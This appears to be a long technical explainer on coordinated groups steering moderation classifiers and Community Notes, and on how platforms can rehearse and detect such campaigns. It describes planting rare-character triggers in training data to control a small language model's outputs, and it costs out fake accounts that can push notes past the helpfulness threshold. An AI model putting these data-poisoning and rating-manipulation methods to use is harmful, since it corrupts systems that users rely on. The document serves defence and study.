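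A guarantee of 98% success adds almost nothing when the group wants posts with its signal to be allowed, because the platform already allows about 98% of all posts. The 2% not covered by the guarantee could include every violating post, since only 1% of posts break the rules. The bound is much more informative when the group wants harmless posts flagged, because the platform normally flags only 1% of them. To study evasion, the operator should calculate α, ξ and success among violating posts only.

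The group may still have some success when the bound guarantees nothing. In the invented rehearsal, where the slogan appears in 0.2% of other posts, the bound gives no guarantee at an α of 0.1%, yet the model flags 11% of harmless slogan posts. And if nobody else uses a signal, ξ is zero, so the simple bound guarantees complete success even to a single person, because it assumes a perfect learner. A real model wouldn't learn much from one example in a million.

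The theory also assumes that the group's members are a random sample of users before they change anything. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, call this neutrality and think it reasonable when people join for reasons unrelated to their data. A network of spam accounts hardly meets that condition. The researchers show that similar bounds hold for a group that differs from other users, with a correction that grows in proportion to the difference.

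### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They used 25,000 to train a small language model to recognise up to ten computing skills, and the other 4,783 to test it. The simulated group inserted a rare character, a small dash, after every 20 words of its members' résumés. The researchers measured success by inserting the same character into all the test résumés and counting how often the model predicted the group's chosen skill. They trained the model more than 2,000 times.

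When the group could change both the résumés and their labels, it consistently controlled the model's predictions with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. Placing the character every 10 words or every 50 made little difference. Training the model for less time reduced the group's success, which fits the theory that a less accurate learner is harder to steer.

Members of a real platform often can't choose their labels. In a second version, the group could change only the text of résumés that already had the chosen label. It then needed about 10% of the résumés with that label, which was 1%, 2% or 5% of the whole data set, depending on how common the label was. Even then, the model reliably included the chosen skill among its predictions but didn't consistently rank it first. A moderation classifier usually makes one decision about each post, so the inconsistent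 ranking may be the better guide to how well a campaign would work against one.

Karan and colleagues' restatement of the theory in *Sync or Sink* shows why text alone is less effective. With a perfect learner, the guarantee becomes

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/(pα)) × ξ

where every input must have at least a probability p of carrying the chosen label in ordinary data. At an α of 0.5% and a ξ of 0.01%, the guarantee is 98% if p is a half and 82% if p is a tenth. If p is one in a hundred, there is no guarantee at all. When a post is a clear violation, hardly anyone labels it "allowed", so a group that controls only text has little to work with.

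That protection depends on accurate labels. When Hardt and colleagues randomised a small fraction of the labels in the training data, the text-only group controlled the model's top prediction far more often. A classifier trained on careless reviewers' labels may therefore be easier to manipulate, even if none of the reviewers is working with the group. The operator can check this by repeating the rehearsal with extra labelling errors.

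### Groups that make mistakes or get in each other's way

The simulated members in the résumé experiment followed their instructions perfectly. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan and colleagues repeated the experiment with members who sometimes used the wrong character, put it in the wrong place or attached a random label. They used 20,000 training résumés and ran every condition 15 times.

A perfectly coordinated group with 0.5% of the data, or 100 résumés, succeeded nearly 100% of the time. When up to half the members got both the character and the label wrong, success fell to just under 60%. At that size, mistakes in the text alone lowered success much less. Success also fell less when members put the right character in the wrong places than when they put the wrong character at the right intervals.

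A group with 0.25% of the data and a 10% error rate did better than one with 0.5% and a 40% error rate, even though it had only about 45 correct résumés and the larger group had about 60. The larger group's 40 or so incorrect résumés must therefore have hurt its results, not just wasted effort. A rehearsal without errors is a reasonable model of one person running 1,000 automated accounts, but it will overstate what 1,000 volunteers with a page of instructions can do, so the operator should rehearse both with and without errors.

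Several groups may also act at once, and one can reduce another's success even if neither knows the other exists. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) used the same résumé task and found cases in which a group's success rate fell from nearly 100% when it acted alone to nearly 25% when a second group also acted.

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the bound to this situation. If the learner is perfect and Δ is 1, the bound for group c is

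S ≥ 1 − ξ_c × (1 − ᾱ)/α_c − ξ × (ᾱ − α_c − β_c)/α_c

The first subtracted term is the penalty from ordinary data, as before, where ᾱ is now the combined share of all the groups. The second is the penalty from rival groups, where ξ measures how often other groups' examples carry this group's signal, and β_c is the combined share of the other groups that want the same label.

Suppose two groups each control 0.5% of the data, and the first group's signal appears in 0.01% of ordinary examples. If the second group never uses that signal, the first group is guaranteed a success rate of about 98%. If half of the second group's examples contain the signal but have a different label, the guarantee falls to about 48%. It returns to 98% if both groups want the same label.

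Real models may not separate signals this neatly. In one case from the two-group experiments, both groups did badly even though they used different characters and had different goals. Karan and colleagues suggest in *Sync or Sink* that the characters may have looked similar enough to the model to count as overlapping. That is plausible, but it stretches the definition of overlap, because the formula counts only inputs that contain the same signal. An operator worried about rival groups would have to simulate them together.

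A rival group can weaken the first group's campaign, but it can also leave the operator with two sets of bad examples. The rehearsal should therefore measure how the classifier handles ordinary posts as well as both groups' targets.

### Limiting each example's influence

One possible defence is to train the model so that no single example can change it much. Differential privacy does this to protect personal data. Usually, the platform caps how far each example can push the model's weights during training, then adds random noise. The platform also sets a privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy but more noise.

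Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, tested whether this also weakens coordinated groups. They trained models on résumés, handwritten digits, small photographs and bank-marketing records, with privacy budgets from 1 to 15. Smaller budgets give stronger privacy, and on all four datasets they raised the share of the data a group needed for a success rate near 100%. But stronger privacy also made the models less accurate, and the researchers conclude that a company can't block a sizeable group this way without making its model uncompetitive.

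Part of the problem is that the formal guarantee covers one person, and its budget grows in proportion to the size of the group. A budget of 1 means that one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7 (apart from a tiny failure probability). For 100 people acting together, the budget is 100 and the factor is about 2.7 to the power of 100, which is too large to rule out anything of practical interest. The experiments show that the noise can still make the group's task harder, but the operator has to measure how much.

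Solanki and colleagues also suggest that people might be more willing to join a campaign if they believe the noise hides what they did. They leave open whether a group has most influence over the original training text, the later fine-tuning data or the preference ratings, which matters for moderators built on language models. Until somebody answers this, an operator that collects all three should rehearse a campaign against each one it updates.

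### The same method for workers and attackers

Hardt and colleagues had in mind freelancers and delivery drivers, who depend on a platform's algorithm for work but have little say in how it affects them. Changing their data together gives these workers some leverage. The researchers call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" but acknowledge that it is technically close to data poisoning, and Solanki and colleagues warn that groups could misuse it. The formulas do not account for the group's motives.

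A rehearsal shows how far a group could move the classifier, but not whether the operator should stop the group. Suppose members of a religious minority find that the classifier keeps removing their harmless posts, and they organise to appeal against every removal. In the training data, this looks much like a campaign by spammers to get spam marked as harmless. To tell the two apart, reviewers can check whether the new labels are right for a sample of the disputed posts, without knowing who contested them. If the appeals are correct, the operator should keep the new labels and fix the fault that caused the removals.

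The two kinds of group also grow differently. Hardt and colleagues use a standard economic model in which people can enjoy part of the benefit of a campaign without joining. If joining costs c and outsiders get a fraction γ of the benefit, it is worth joining only when

S(α) > c/(1 − γ)

If outsiders get half the benefit that participants get, and the burden of joining equals 30% of the full benefit, self-interested people won't join until the campaign is already succeeding 60% of the time. Volunteers need some other reason to start. A spammer who buys accounts doesn't have this problem, so the operator shouldn't rely on recruitment being difficult.

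### What a simulation leaves out

Simulated participants can get examples into the training data more easily than real ones could. In the invented campaign, each of the 112 accounts publishes ten posts and makes 200 reports in a week, because every post needs 20 reports. Account checks might catch many of these accounts. If the platform removes 60% of the group's examples before retraining, the group has to produce 2,800 to get 1,120 into the training data.

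Many platforms could also give less weight to reports from new or unreliable accounts. If the simulated accounts have a tenth of the normal weight, each post needs 200 of their reports instead of 20 to reach the limit. A patient group can get around this by reporting real violations for a few months first. The operator can simulate that by giving some accounts a good record from the start.

Human review removes false labels but not correct ones. If reviewers check every reported post and overturn 90% of the false reports, 10% of the group's false labels remain. Review won't stop a group that writes ordinary, allowed posts containing a chosen phrase, because reviewers will correctly approve every one.

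Multiplying the pass rates of these protections may overstate their combined effect. If account checks let 40% of the group's examples through and reviewers then let 10% of those through, multiplying the rates suggests that the group would need 28,000 examples instead of 1,120. But the accounts that get past the checks may be the ones with the most convincing posts and the most plausible reports, in which case reviewers will catch fewer of them. The operator should add the checks to the shadow copy and measure their combined effect where it can.

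Honest users' reactions are the hardest part to simulate, because the shadow copy replays what people did when there was no campaign. People whose posts disappear may appeal, which adds correct labels to the training data. They may also stop using the slogan, leaving the group's examples as a larger share of the posts that contain it. Thousands of others may start using it in protest. If that raises the signal's share of data from outside the group from 0.01% to 0.1%, the guarantee for a group that contributes 0.5% of the data falls from 98% to 80%, by the earlier calculation. Some users might join the group instead.

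The operator can run the rehearsal under several of these assumptions and report the range of results. It can also shorten the simulated campaign to allow for alarms on the live system. If the logs contain a past campaign, the best check is to replay those accounts' posts and reports on a copy of the model from that time. If the copy's decisions change much more than the live system's did, the simulation has probably left out a protection that works.

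## A worked case of coordinated ratings in Community Notes

Community Notes is the fact-checking system on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to everyone only if an algorithm classifies it as helpful based on these ratings. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can run their own copy of the system and test a coordinated rating campaign on it, which they can't do with most platforms. Meta, TikTok and Google now have similar systems.

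Most notes never appear publicly. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that volunteers had written 1.85 million notes by January 2025. The algorithm rated 7.9% of them helpful and 4.0% unhelpful, and the other 88.1% needed more ratings.

### How the algorithm scores a note

The algorithm counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. It models each rating as a sum of four parts:

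predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the overall average, iᵤ is the rater's leniency and iₙ is the note's helpfulness. The values fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to political leaning. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm estimates all these values together from the ratings alone, choosing those that best reproduce them, with a penalty for large values.

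*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a note needs an iₙ above about 0.40 and an fₙ between −0.5 and 0.5 to appear.

Suppose every rater has average leniency and sits at either +0.5 or −0.5 on the viewpoint scale. The overall average and the average leniency are both 0.17, so a helpful rating leaves 1 − 0.17 − 0.17 = 0.66 for the note's helpfulness and viewpoint to explain. An unhelpful rating leaves −0.34. With penalty weights of 0.15 on helpfulness and 0.03 on viewpoint, the values Truong and colleagues give, a simplified calculation for a single note produces these results:

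| Ratings | Helpfulness, iₙ | Viewpoint, fₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from +0.5, all helpful | 0.28 | 0.69 | No |
| Half from each side, all helpful | 0.57 | 0 | Yes |
| Half from each side, with +0.5 rating it helpful and −0.5 unhelpful | 0.14 | 0.89 | No |

The ratings in the first row could mean that the note is helpful, or only that it appeals to people at +0.5. The algorithm attributes more than half of the support to viewpoint because the penalty on viewpoint is lighter. The note's helpfulness would stay below 0.30 however many raters at +0.5 were added. A group therefore can't get a note shown just by being large, if the algorithm has placed its members correctly. But the algorithm infers their viewpoints from their past ratings, which the members control.

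### How many bad raters it takes

Real ratings don't reveal which notes are truly helpful, so Truong and colleagues simulated everything except the algorithm. Each of their main datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, spread across notes and raters much as they are on X. The researchers gave every note a true helpfulness and every rater a true viewpoint and leniency. They then ran X's published code on the simulated ratings and compared its decisions with the correct ones.

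The analysis focused on two error rates. The suppression rate is the share of truly helpful notes that the algorithm doesn't publish, and the pollution rate is the share of published notes that aren't truly helpful.

Suppression was high even when every rater was honest. The researchers report rates above 40% in their main experiments, but elsewhere give 30% to 40% for the simplest setting. When raters differed greatly in leniency, the rate exceeded 80%. Suppression was only 1.3% in a separate test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes. A shortage of ratings in the main experiments probably explains much of the difference, though the notes in the separate test also varied less in helpfulness. So if 45% of helpful notes went unpublished during a campaign, most of them might have gone unpublished without it.

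The researchers then added two kinds of bad rater. Indiscriminate raters marked down any note they thought was helpful enough to publish, while coordinated raters did this only to notes on one side of the viewpoint scale. Suppression and pollution both reached 100% when about 12% of raters were consistently and indiscriminately bad. Coordinated raters suppressed every helpful note on the targeted side when they made up about 20% of raters, and pollution there reached 100% at about 25%. Notes on the other side were almost unaffected. The 12% figure comes from a single simulated dataset at each setting, while the coordinated results are averages over 100 datasets.

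More coordinated raters were needed partly because each one gave fewer false ratings. About 38% of the simulated notes had a true helpfulness above 0.40. An indiscriminate rater marked down all of these they saw, while a coordinated rater marked down only the half on the targeted side and rated the other side's notes honestly. At the point of total suppression, false ratings made up about 4.6% of all ratings in the indiscriminate case (12% × 38%) and 3.8% in the coordinated case (20% × 19%).

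This doesn't fully explain the gap, because a given share of bad raters produces the same proportion of false ratings on a targeted note in both cases. Truong and colleagues attribute the indiscriminate breakdown to a filter that removes raters who often disagree with the algorithm's final decisions. Once there are enough bad raters, they change those decisions and pass the filter. But switching the filter off made little difference in their supplementary tests, so its failure can't be the main cause.

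A more likely cause is that the algorithm has only one scale for disagreement. If enough people reject the same notes, that scale may start to separate bad raters from honest ones instead of separating political views. Helpful notes would then look one-sided. A group that disputed only half of the helpful notes would have to be larger to have this effect. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but they found that the algorithm became much worse at estimating how one-sided notes were, even on the side nobody had targeted.

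Even at a pollution rate of 100%, the algorithm can publish fewer unhelpful notes than it would without coordinated raters, because it publishes far fewer notes overall. When coordinated raters exceeded 20%, the share of targeted notes it published fell from about 20% to about 1%. For 10,000 targeted notes, that is a drop from about 2,000 published notes to about 100. All 100 might be unhelpful, but at the honest pollution rate of 30% to 40%, the original 2,000 included 600 to 800 unhelpful notes. The main harm is the loss of the other 1,200 to 1,400 notes, which were helpful.

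The 20% figure assumes raters who aren't polarised and who rate notes from both sides equally. Under other assumptions, the share of coordinated raters needed to suppress 90% of the targeted helpful notes fell to as little as 5%.

### How few ratings can move one note

A group that cares about a single note can have all its members rate it. Selvam and colleagues used historical data from X to measure how easily such ratings could push a note over the helpfulness threshold. Their Manipulation Resistance Score is the fewest added ratings needed, so a score of 6 means that six optimally chosen ratings would be enough. The added ratings come from accounts made to appear to hold different views, so the algorithm counts their agreement as consensus.

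Calculating the exact minimum would mean checking a vast number of combinations, so the researchers had a program repeatedly add the most effective rating and recalculate the note's values. Under the core formula, this can overestimate the score but not underestimate it. They considered only notes less than two weeks old, because X locks the status of older ones.

The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten added ratings. The accounts' apparent viewpoints lie between −0.4 and 0.4 in the narrower range and between −1 and 1 in the wider range.

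| Note's helpfulness before the attack | Narrower range | Wider range |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (X's limit for "not helpful") | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (25th percentile) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure, "up to 10.7%" of notes below the median, assumes the wider range. Real raters occupy that range, but the simulated accounts covered only the narrower one, so 7.0% has better support.

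Each row also includes the notes in the rows above it, which obscures where vulnerable notes are concentrated. Only 1.0% of notes below the 25th percentile are vulnerable, compared with 10.7% of those below the median, so about 20% of notes between the two are vulnerable. Very unpopular notes are hard to raise through coordinated ratings. An operator with limited reviewing time could concentrate on notes that have recently risen from the middle of the range.

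A low helpfulness value also doesn't prove that a note is wrong. In the simulations by Truong and colleagues, the algorithm withheld many helpful notes, and some of the real notes below the median may deserve to appear. A blind review of the vulnerable notes would show how many of them do.

Selvam and colleagues found a separate fault in the formula that occasionally lets a "not helpful" rating raise a note's helpfulness. When the raters' values are fixed, the algorithm in effect fits a straight line to the ratings, and iₙ is the line's height at the neutral viewpoint. If nearly all the ratings come from one side, a single low rating can tilt the line and raise its height at that viewpoint. An honest rater could cause this by accident, so anyone running a similar system should check for it.

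### What ten ratings cost

The researchers estimate the attacker's cost by adding up preparation, accounts and ratings:

$0 + (10 × $3) + (10 × $0.05) = $30.50

Preparation costs almost nothing because X's code and data are free. Each account needs a verified phone number, and a cheap prepaid plan costs $3 a month. A rating takes about ten seconds, which costs five cents at California's minimum wage.

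The estimate covers one month of phone service, but X requires accounts to be at least six months old to rate notes. If the attacker has to keep every number for six months, phone service costs $180 instead of $30. The estimate also omits the work of making the accounts appear to hold different views. In the simulation, this took 100 ratings per account, or about $50 for ten accounts at five cents a rating. With both additions, the first note costs about $230.

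An attacker can then reuse the accounts. If they manipulate 20 notes, the average cost falls to about $12 a note, even with the higher estimate. But reuse risks detection, because X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes.

### Counting a random sample of raters

Suppose X counted ratings on each note from only a random 1% of eligible accounts. An attacker who needed ten accounts in the sample would have to control about 1,000 to get ten on average. The accounts would cost $3,000 instead of $30, raising the total from $30.50 to $3,000.50. Even then, the attacker would get ten or more into the sample only about 54% of the time.

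This hundredfold increase holds only if the attacker still needs ten counted ratings. If a note has 200 honest ratings and the system counts only 1% of them, about two remain, and far fewer than ten false ratings might outweigh them. A sampling scheme therefore needs enough honest ratings in the sample, which could mean asking more people to rate each note.

X has deployed a related safeguard, which Selvam and colleagues call population sample filtering. All eligible volunteers can still rate any note, but X also asks some of them for ratings and recalculates each note's score from these requested ratings alone. If this score differs too much from the one based on all ratings, X doesn't show the note. An attacker who sends accounts to rate a chosen note can't easily make X request ratings of that note from those accounts.

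The 1% rate is only an illustration, and the researchers don't report how much the deployed version raises the number of ratings or accounts an attacker needs. An operator could find out by calculating the Manipulation Resistance Score with and without the safeguard. The calculation should also include the share of good notes that the safeguard blocks.

According to the researchers, the safeguard can stop a note from appearing but can't restore one that a group has voted down. They also report that many notes X already shows could lose their status after a handful of added ratings. X sometimes makes this slightly harder by letting a note stay up until its helpfulness falls below 0.39 instead of 0.40.

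Giving less influence to unreliable raters might protect notes from being voted down. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) tested this in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, using 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Their version of the algorithm gives more weight to raters whose past ratings agree with its estimates of note quality, after allowing for viewpoint. The researchers simulated 100 groups of like-minded raters who gave the lowest rating to highly rated notes from the other side. The largest groups had 80 members, and the 100 groups together made up about 1.9% of all raters.

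The new weights reduced the average squared change in the targeted notes' scores by 8% to 39%, depending on the size of the groups. Squaring exaggerates the benefit, since the typical distance a score moved fell by only about 4% to 22%. These figures don't show how many notes would have dropped below the threshold, which is what matters to readers.

### Why the two main results differ

| | Truong and colleagues | Selvam and colleagues |
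|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Simulated | Real, with simulated ratings added |
| Attackers' aim | Suppress all helpful notes on one side | Get one low-scoring note shown |
| Where attackers rate | Notes assigned at random | The chosen note |
| Result | About 20% of raters needed | Fewer than ten ratings needed for 7.0% to 10.7% of notes below the median |
| Safeguards in the test | A filter for raters who often disagree with decisions | None beyond the core formula |
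| Disclosed ties or funding | Swiss and US public research funders and the Knight Foundation | Four of seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI; another was an intern there |

The two results differ less than they seem to. The simulated notes averaged 92 ratings each, so a fifth of the raters would supply about 18 ratings on an average note. That is roughly twice the number in the other study, which counted only the most vulnerable notes and placed every rating for maximum effect. The main difference is the number of notes under attack. Neither result gives the participating share (α) that a real group would need, because that share depends on how many notes the group targets and whether its members can choose them.

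Both studies leave out most of X's defences. X looks for accounts that rate in suspiciously similar ways, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. Selvam and colleagues expect this last rule to add little protection, since the attacker's accounts already appear to be on both sides. The other two should matter more when an attacker reuses accounts.

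The historical test also stops as soon as a note crosses the threshold. On the live system, a newly visible note attracts more ratings from honest volunteers and may soon disappear. A rehearsal could add honest ratings at the usual rate after the note appears and measure how long it stays up.

The X employees involved know the system well, and they helped publish an unflattering result and fix a weakness. They also have an interest in showing that the full system is safer than its core formula. Their account of the other safeguards is plausible, but it mostly describes the safeguards without testing them, so outsiders should test as much of it as the published code allows.

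### Evidence of real campaigns

Neither study shows how often anyone manipulates Community Notes this way. Truong and colleagues invented their raters, and Selvam and colleagues added simulated ratings to a copy of the historical ratings without looking for past campaigns. The historical ratings may already include some from coordinated groups, which the calculation would treat as honest.

Reporters have found groups that at least tried a simpler approach. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers that asked them to rate a note on one of its X posts "not helpful". X had begun showing the note about three hours after somebody proposed it. About a day after the appeal, the note lost its helpful status. The reporters found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and one other.

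The appeal may not have caused the change. Notes can lose their status as more people rate them, and many of the subscribers were probably not eligible to rate. A researcher could use X's published ratings to compare notes targeted by such appeals with other notes of the same age and score. If the targeted notes lost their status much more often, that would be reasonable evidence that the appeals worked. The comparison would not cover groups that organise in private.

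## Detecting a sudden shift in the live system

Outsiders can search X's published ratings for past campaigns, but on most platforms only the operator has such data, and it must start collecting it before a campaign begins. If removals suddenly double, the total doesn't show whether the classifier may have changed, users may be posting different things, or a group may be misusing the report button.

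### What to record

The most useful daily record is the classifier's decisions on a probe set, the fixed set of labelled posts described in the section on rehearsals. The operator sends these posts through the live filters, model and threshold without publishing them. If the model always gives the same input the same score, even one changed decision shows that something in the system has changed. A language model's output may vary from run to run, so the operator has to measure that variation first.

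The operator also records the scores of live posts, the number of reports per post and per reporter, and the number of successful appeals. Reviewers label a random sample of posts each day without seeing the classifier's decisions. The table shows what usually happens to each measurement.

| Measurement | The classifier has changed | Users are posting different things | A group is filing more reports |
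|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions on the probe set | Move | Stay the same | Stay the same, unless the operator retrains on the reports |
| Scores of live posts | Usually move | Usually move | Stay the same |
| Reports per post | Little change at first | May rise | Rise on the targeted posts |
| Successful appeals | Rise if the classifier removes more harmless posts | May rise | Rise if reports alone can hide posts |
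| Reviewed random sample | Error rates change | Share of violating posts may change | Little change |

Replaying posts through both the old and current versions of the classifier shows how much of a shift comes from the posts and how much from the classifier. Suppose the invented platform normally flags 18,900 posts on a Monday but flags 25,000 this Monday. In the replay, last week's version flags 24,600 of this Monday's posts, and the current version flags 19,200 of last Monday's. So nearly all of the increase comes from the posts.

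Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022) contains an example of each cause. The number of spam items Meta acted on rose from 734 million to 1.4 billion because of attacks by spammers in August. Action on terrorism-related content on Instagram rose from 1.9 million items to 2.2 million because Meta had wrongly added harmless videos to the bank it uses to recognise banned ones. Meta eventually restored the harmless videos.

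A probe set would probably have missed the Instagram error, because a matching bank affects only copies of the videos in it. It would also have missed most of the rehearsed slogan campaign if none of the probe posts contained the slogan. The set needs posts about every topic a group is likely to target. The operator should add new posts regularly and keep the old ones for comparison.

Ordinary retraining also changes some decisions. If it usually changes 10 to 20 decisions out of 5,000 and this week it changes 90, the operator should read those 90 posts. If 70 of them contain the same phrase, the operator should look for that phrase in the new training data.

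Successful appeals are a useful signal only if someone reviews appeals properly. In CBS News' *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations*, a teacher whose account Meta had banned says the company rejected his appeal within minutes. If an automated system rejects appeals by repeating the original mistake, the number of successful appeals will stay low no matter how many bans are wrong.

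The random sample doesn't have this problem, but it has to be large. Of 1,000 random posts on the invented platform, about ten break the rules, and the classifier misses about one of those, so comparing one day's sample with the next wouldn't reveal a doubling of the miss rate. Reviewers can check fewer posts if they sample flagged and unflagged posts separately, take extra posts with scores just below the threshold, and weight the results to match the real traffic. A sample of 500 flagged posts is enough to estimate the share of correct flags, normally 48%, to within about four percentage points.

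### A cumulative-sum alarm

Daily figures vary even when nothing is wrong, so the operator needs a rule for when a rise is large enough to investigate. A cumulative-sum alarm (introduced by E. S. Page in 1954) adds up the daily excesses over a baseline, so several moderately high days in a row can set it off even if none would stand out alone.

Suppose the platform normally has 100 successful appeals a day, with a standard deviation of 10. The operator sets up the alarm as follows:

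1. Calculate the mean and standard deviation from a quiet period, and keep them fixed.
2. Choose an allowance, the excess that the operator will ignore on any one day. Here it is 5.
3. Each day, subtract the mean and the allowance from the new count, and add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total exceeds a limit, here 50.

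If xₜ is the count on day t and Sₜ is the running total, then

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 100 − 5)

On an average day the calculation is 100 − 105 = −5, so the total stays at or near zero. If the daily average then jumps to 120, the average values give this result:

| Day after the jump | Count | Count minus 105 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 120 | 15 | 30 |
| 3 | 120 | 15 | 45 |
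| 4 | 120 | 15 | 60 (alarm) |

If the average rises to only 104, each day contributes −1 on average, so the total doesn't build up. The alarm goes off only when several days happen to be unusually high. To detect falls as well, the operator keeps another total with the signs reversed.

### False alarms and delay

A higher limit produces fewer false alarms but delays real alarms. The figures below are averages from a standard approximation, which assumes that daily counts are independent and follow a bell curve.

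| Allowance | Limit | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a rise to 120 | Days to detect a rise to 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 940 | 4 | 60 |
| 5 | 80 | 19,000 | 6 | 170 |
| 2 | 98 | 940 | 6 | 42 |

If each series produces one false alarm every 940 days, an operator who watches 50 independent series, such as appeals in 50 languages, would get one about every 19 days. Raising the limit to 80 reduces this to about one a year, but it then takes two more days to detect the large rise and nearly four more months to detect the small one.

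The small rise can do more damage before the alarm. At the original settings, a rise to 104 produces about 240 extra successful appeals by then, compared with about 80 for a jump to 120. More data would help much more than reducing the allowance to 2, which helps only a little. On a platform with 400 successful appeals a day and a standard deviation of 20, an equivalent alarm would detect the same 4% rise in about 15 days.

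A news story can affect a whole week, so daily counts aren't independent and false alarms will be more common than the table suggests. The operator can adjust for regular differences between weekdays and weekends, then run the alarm on last year's data to see how often it would have gone off. The operator also shouldn't keep recalculating the mean from recent weeks, because a group that raises the count gradually could raise the baseline with it.

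### Telling coordination from a news event

When reports rise suddenly, the operator has to find out separately whether people are coordinating and whether their reports are accurate. A campaign group can organise its members to report real threats, and thousands of strangers can wrongly report a post because they dislike it. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (Shim and Jhaver, 2024) lists political objections, personal vendettas and plans to get a post removed among the reasons people flag posts.

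When many accounts report a post at about the same time, that is only weak evidence that they planned it. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2015) found that users of Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer site, reported half of the bad posts within ten minutes, so a burst of reports soon after a post appears can be normal. It is more suspicious if the same 200 accounts become active within minutes of each other on several occasions, especially if the posts they report are weeks old.

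Repeated text in user reports is more informative when people write it themselves. Everyone who picks "hate speech" from a menu gives the same reason, but 50 identical written paragraphs must have a common source. That source may be harmless, such as a charity's public template.

Overlapping targets are harder to explain by chance. Suppose users report 20,000 different posts in a week, and two accounts each report ten. If they chose at random, they would have 10 × 10 / 20,000, or 0.005, posts in common on average. Six shared posts would be very unlikely by chance, but people who follow the same pages see many of the same posts, so the operator should compare the pair with other accounts that follow those pages.

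An account's history can show whether it was created just before the surge and how often reviewers upheld its earlier reports. But a major event also attracts genuine new users, and attackers may build up a good record in advance.

Independent relabelling is the best way to find out whether the reports are right. Reviewers receive 200 reported posts from the surge mixed with 200 from an ordinary week, without seeing who reported them or how often. If 60% of the posts from the ordinary week break the rules and 58% of those from the surge do, violations have probably increased. If only 5% of the posts from the surge break the rules, most of the reports are wrong, whether or not anyone organised them.

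### When the protest is genuine

Political protest has many of the same signs as manipulation, including new accounts, shared slogans and sudden activity. Suppose a platform has 1,000 surges of activity a year, of which ten are manipulation, and its detector catches 90% of the manipulative surges while wrongly flagging 1% of the genuine ones. It will flag nine manipulative surges and about ten genuine ones. If the platform automatically suspends everyone involved in a flagged surge, it will shut down more genuine surges than manipulative ones.

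Whether the accounts are fake doesn't settle the matter either, because real people can also abuse a reporting system together. According to Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report*, the company identifies covert influence operations by their behaviour, including the use of fake accounts, and not by what they post, which protects unpopular opinions. For groups of real people who do this, *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues, 2022) describes manual investigations in which Meta limits its action to avoid silencing innocent users. The company plans to automate more of this work as it learns the groups' methods, so mistakes will spread faster.

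A case from Serbia shows how a platform's defence against fake activity may be open to manipulation. On 18 January 2026, Instagram suspended or closed more than 20 accounts belonging to media outlets, civic organisations and individuals. Radio Evropa e Lirë, Radio Free Europe's Albanian-language service, reported in *Profilet e rreme në Instagram heshtin zërat kritikë në Serbi* that fake accounts had been following government critics in large numbers. The news site Nova S had gained more than 40,000 followers in a day and lost 25,000 the next. Meta restored most of the suspended accounts within a day and confirmed that it had suspended accounts by mistake.

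If the fake followers caused the suspensions, someone got the critics punished by making them look like manipulators. The evidence that the followers were the cause is incomplete. Mesazhi's *Profilet e rreme në Instagram po i heshtin zërat kritikë në Serbi*, a report on the same analysis, notes that the civic organisation CRTA lost its account without any unusual growth in followers. Nothing published shows that a classifier changed, and an unchanged one could have suspended accounts in response to the new followers.

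Until reviewers have checked the posts, the operator should prefer measures it can easily reverse. For example, it can stop reports from hiding posts automatically or keep the disputed labels out of the training data, neither of which silences anyone. It can hold off on suspending accounts until it has evidence of false reports or fake identities.

### Estimating the cause afterwards

Suppose a classifier is removing harmless posts with a certain slogan more often, and the operator suspects a manipulation campaign. Comparing the removal rates before and after the campaign would also pick up the effects of everything else that changed at the same time.

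A comparison group can remove some of these effects. The operator picks similar posts that the group didn't target, such as those with another slogan from the same debate. All these figures are invented:

| Harmless posts removed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted slogan | 1.2% | 9.2% | 8.0 points |
| Comparison slogan | 1.3% | 2.3% | 1.0 point |

The estimated effect is 8.0 − 1.0 = 7.0 points. This assumes that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the campaign. The operator can check whether the two rates moved together in earlier months. The estimate will be too low if the campaign also affected the comparison posts.

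When there is no suitable comparison group, an interrupted time series uses the earlier trend instead. The usual model is

yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − T)Dₜ

where yₜ is the number of wrongful removals in week t, and the campaign starts in week T. D is 0 before the start and 1 afterwards. The values a and b describe the original level and trend, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in the trend.

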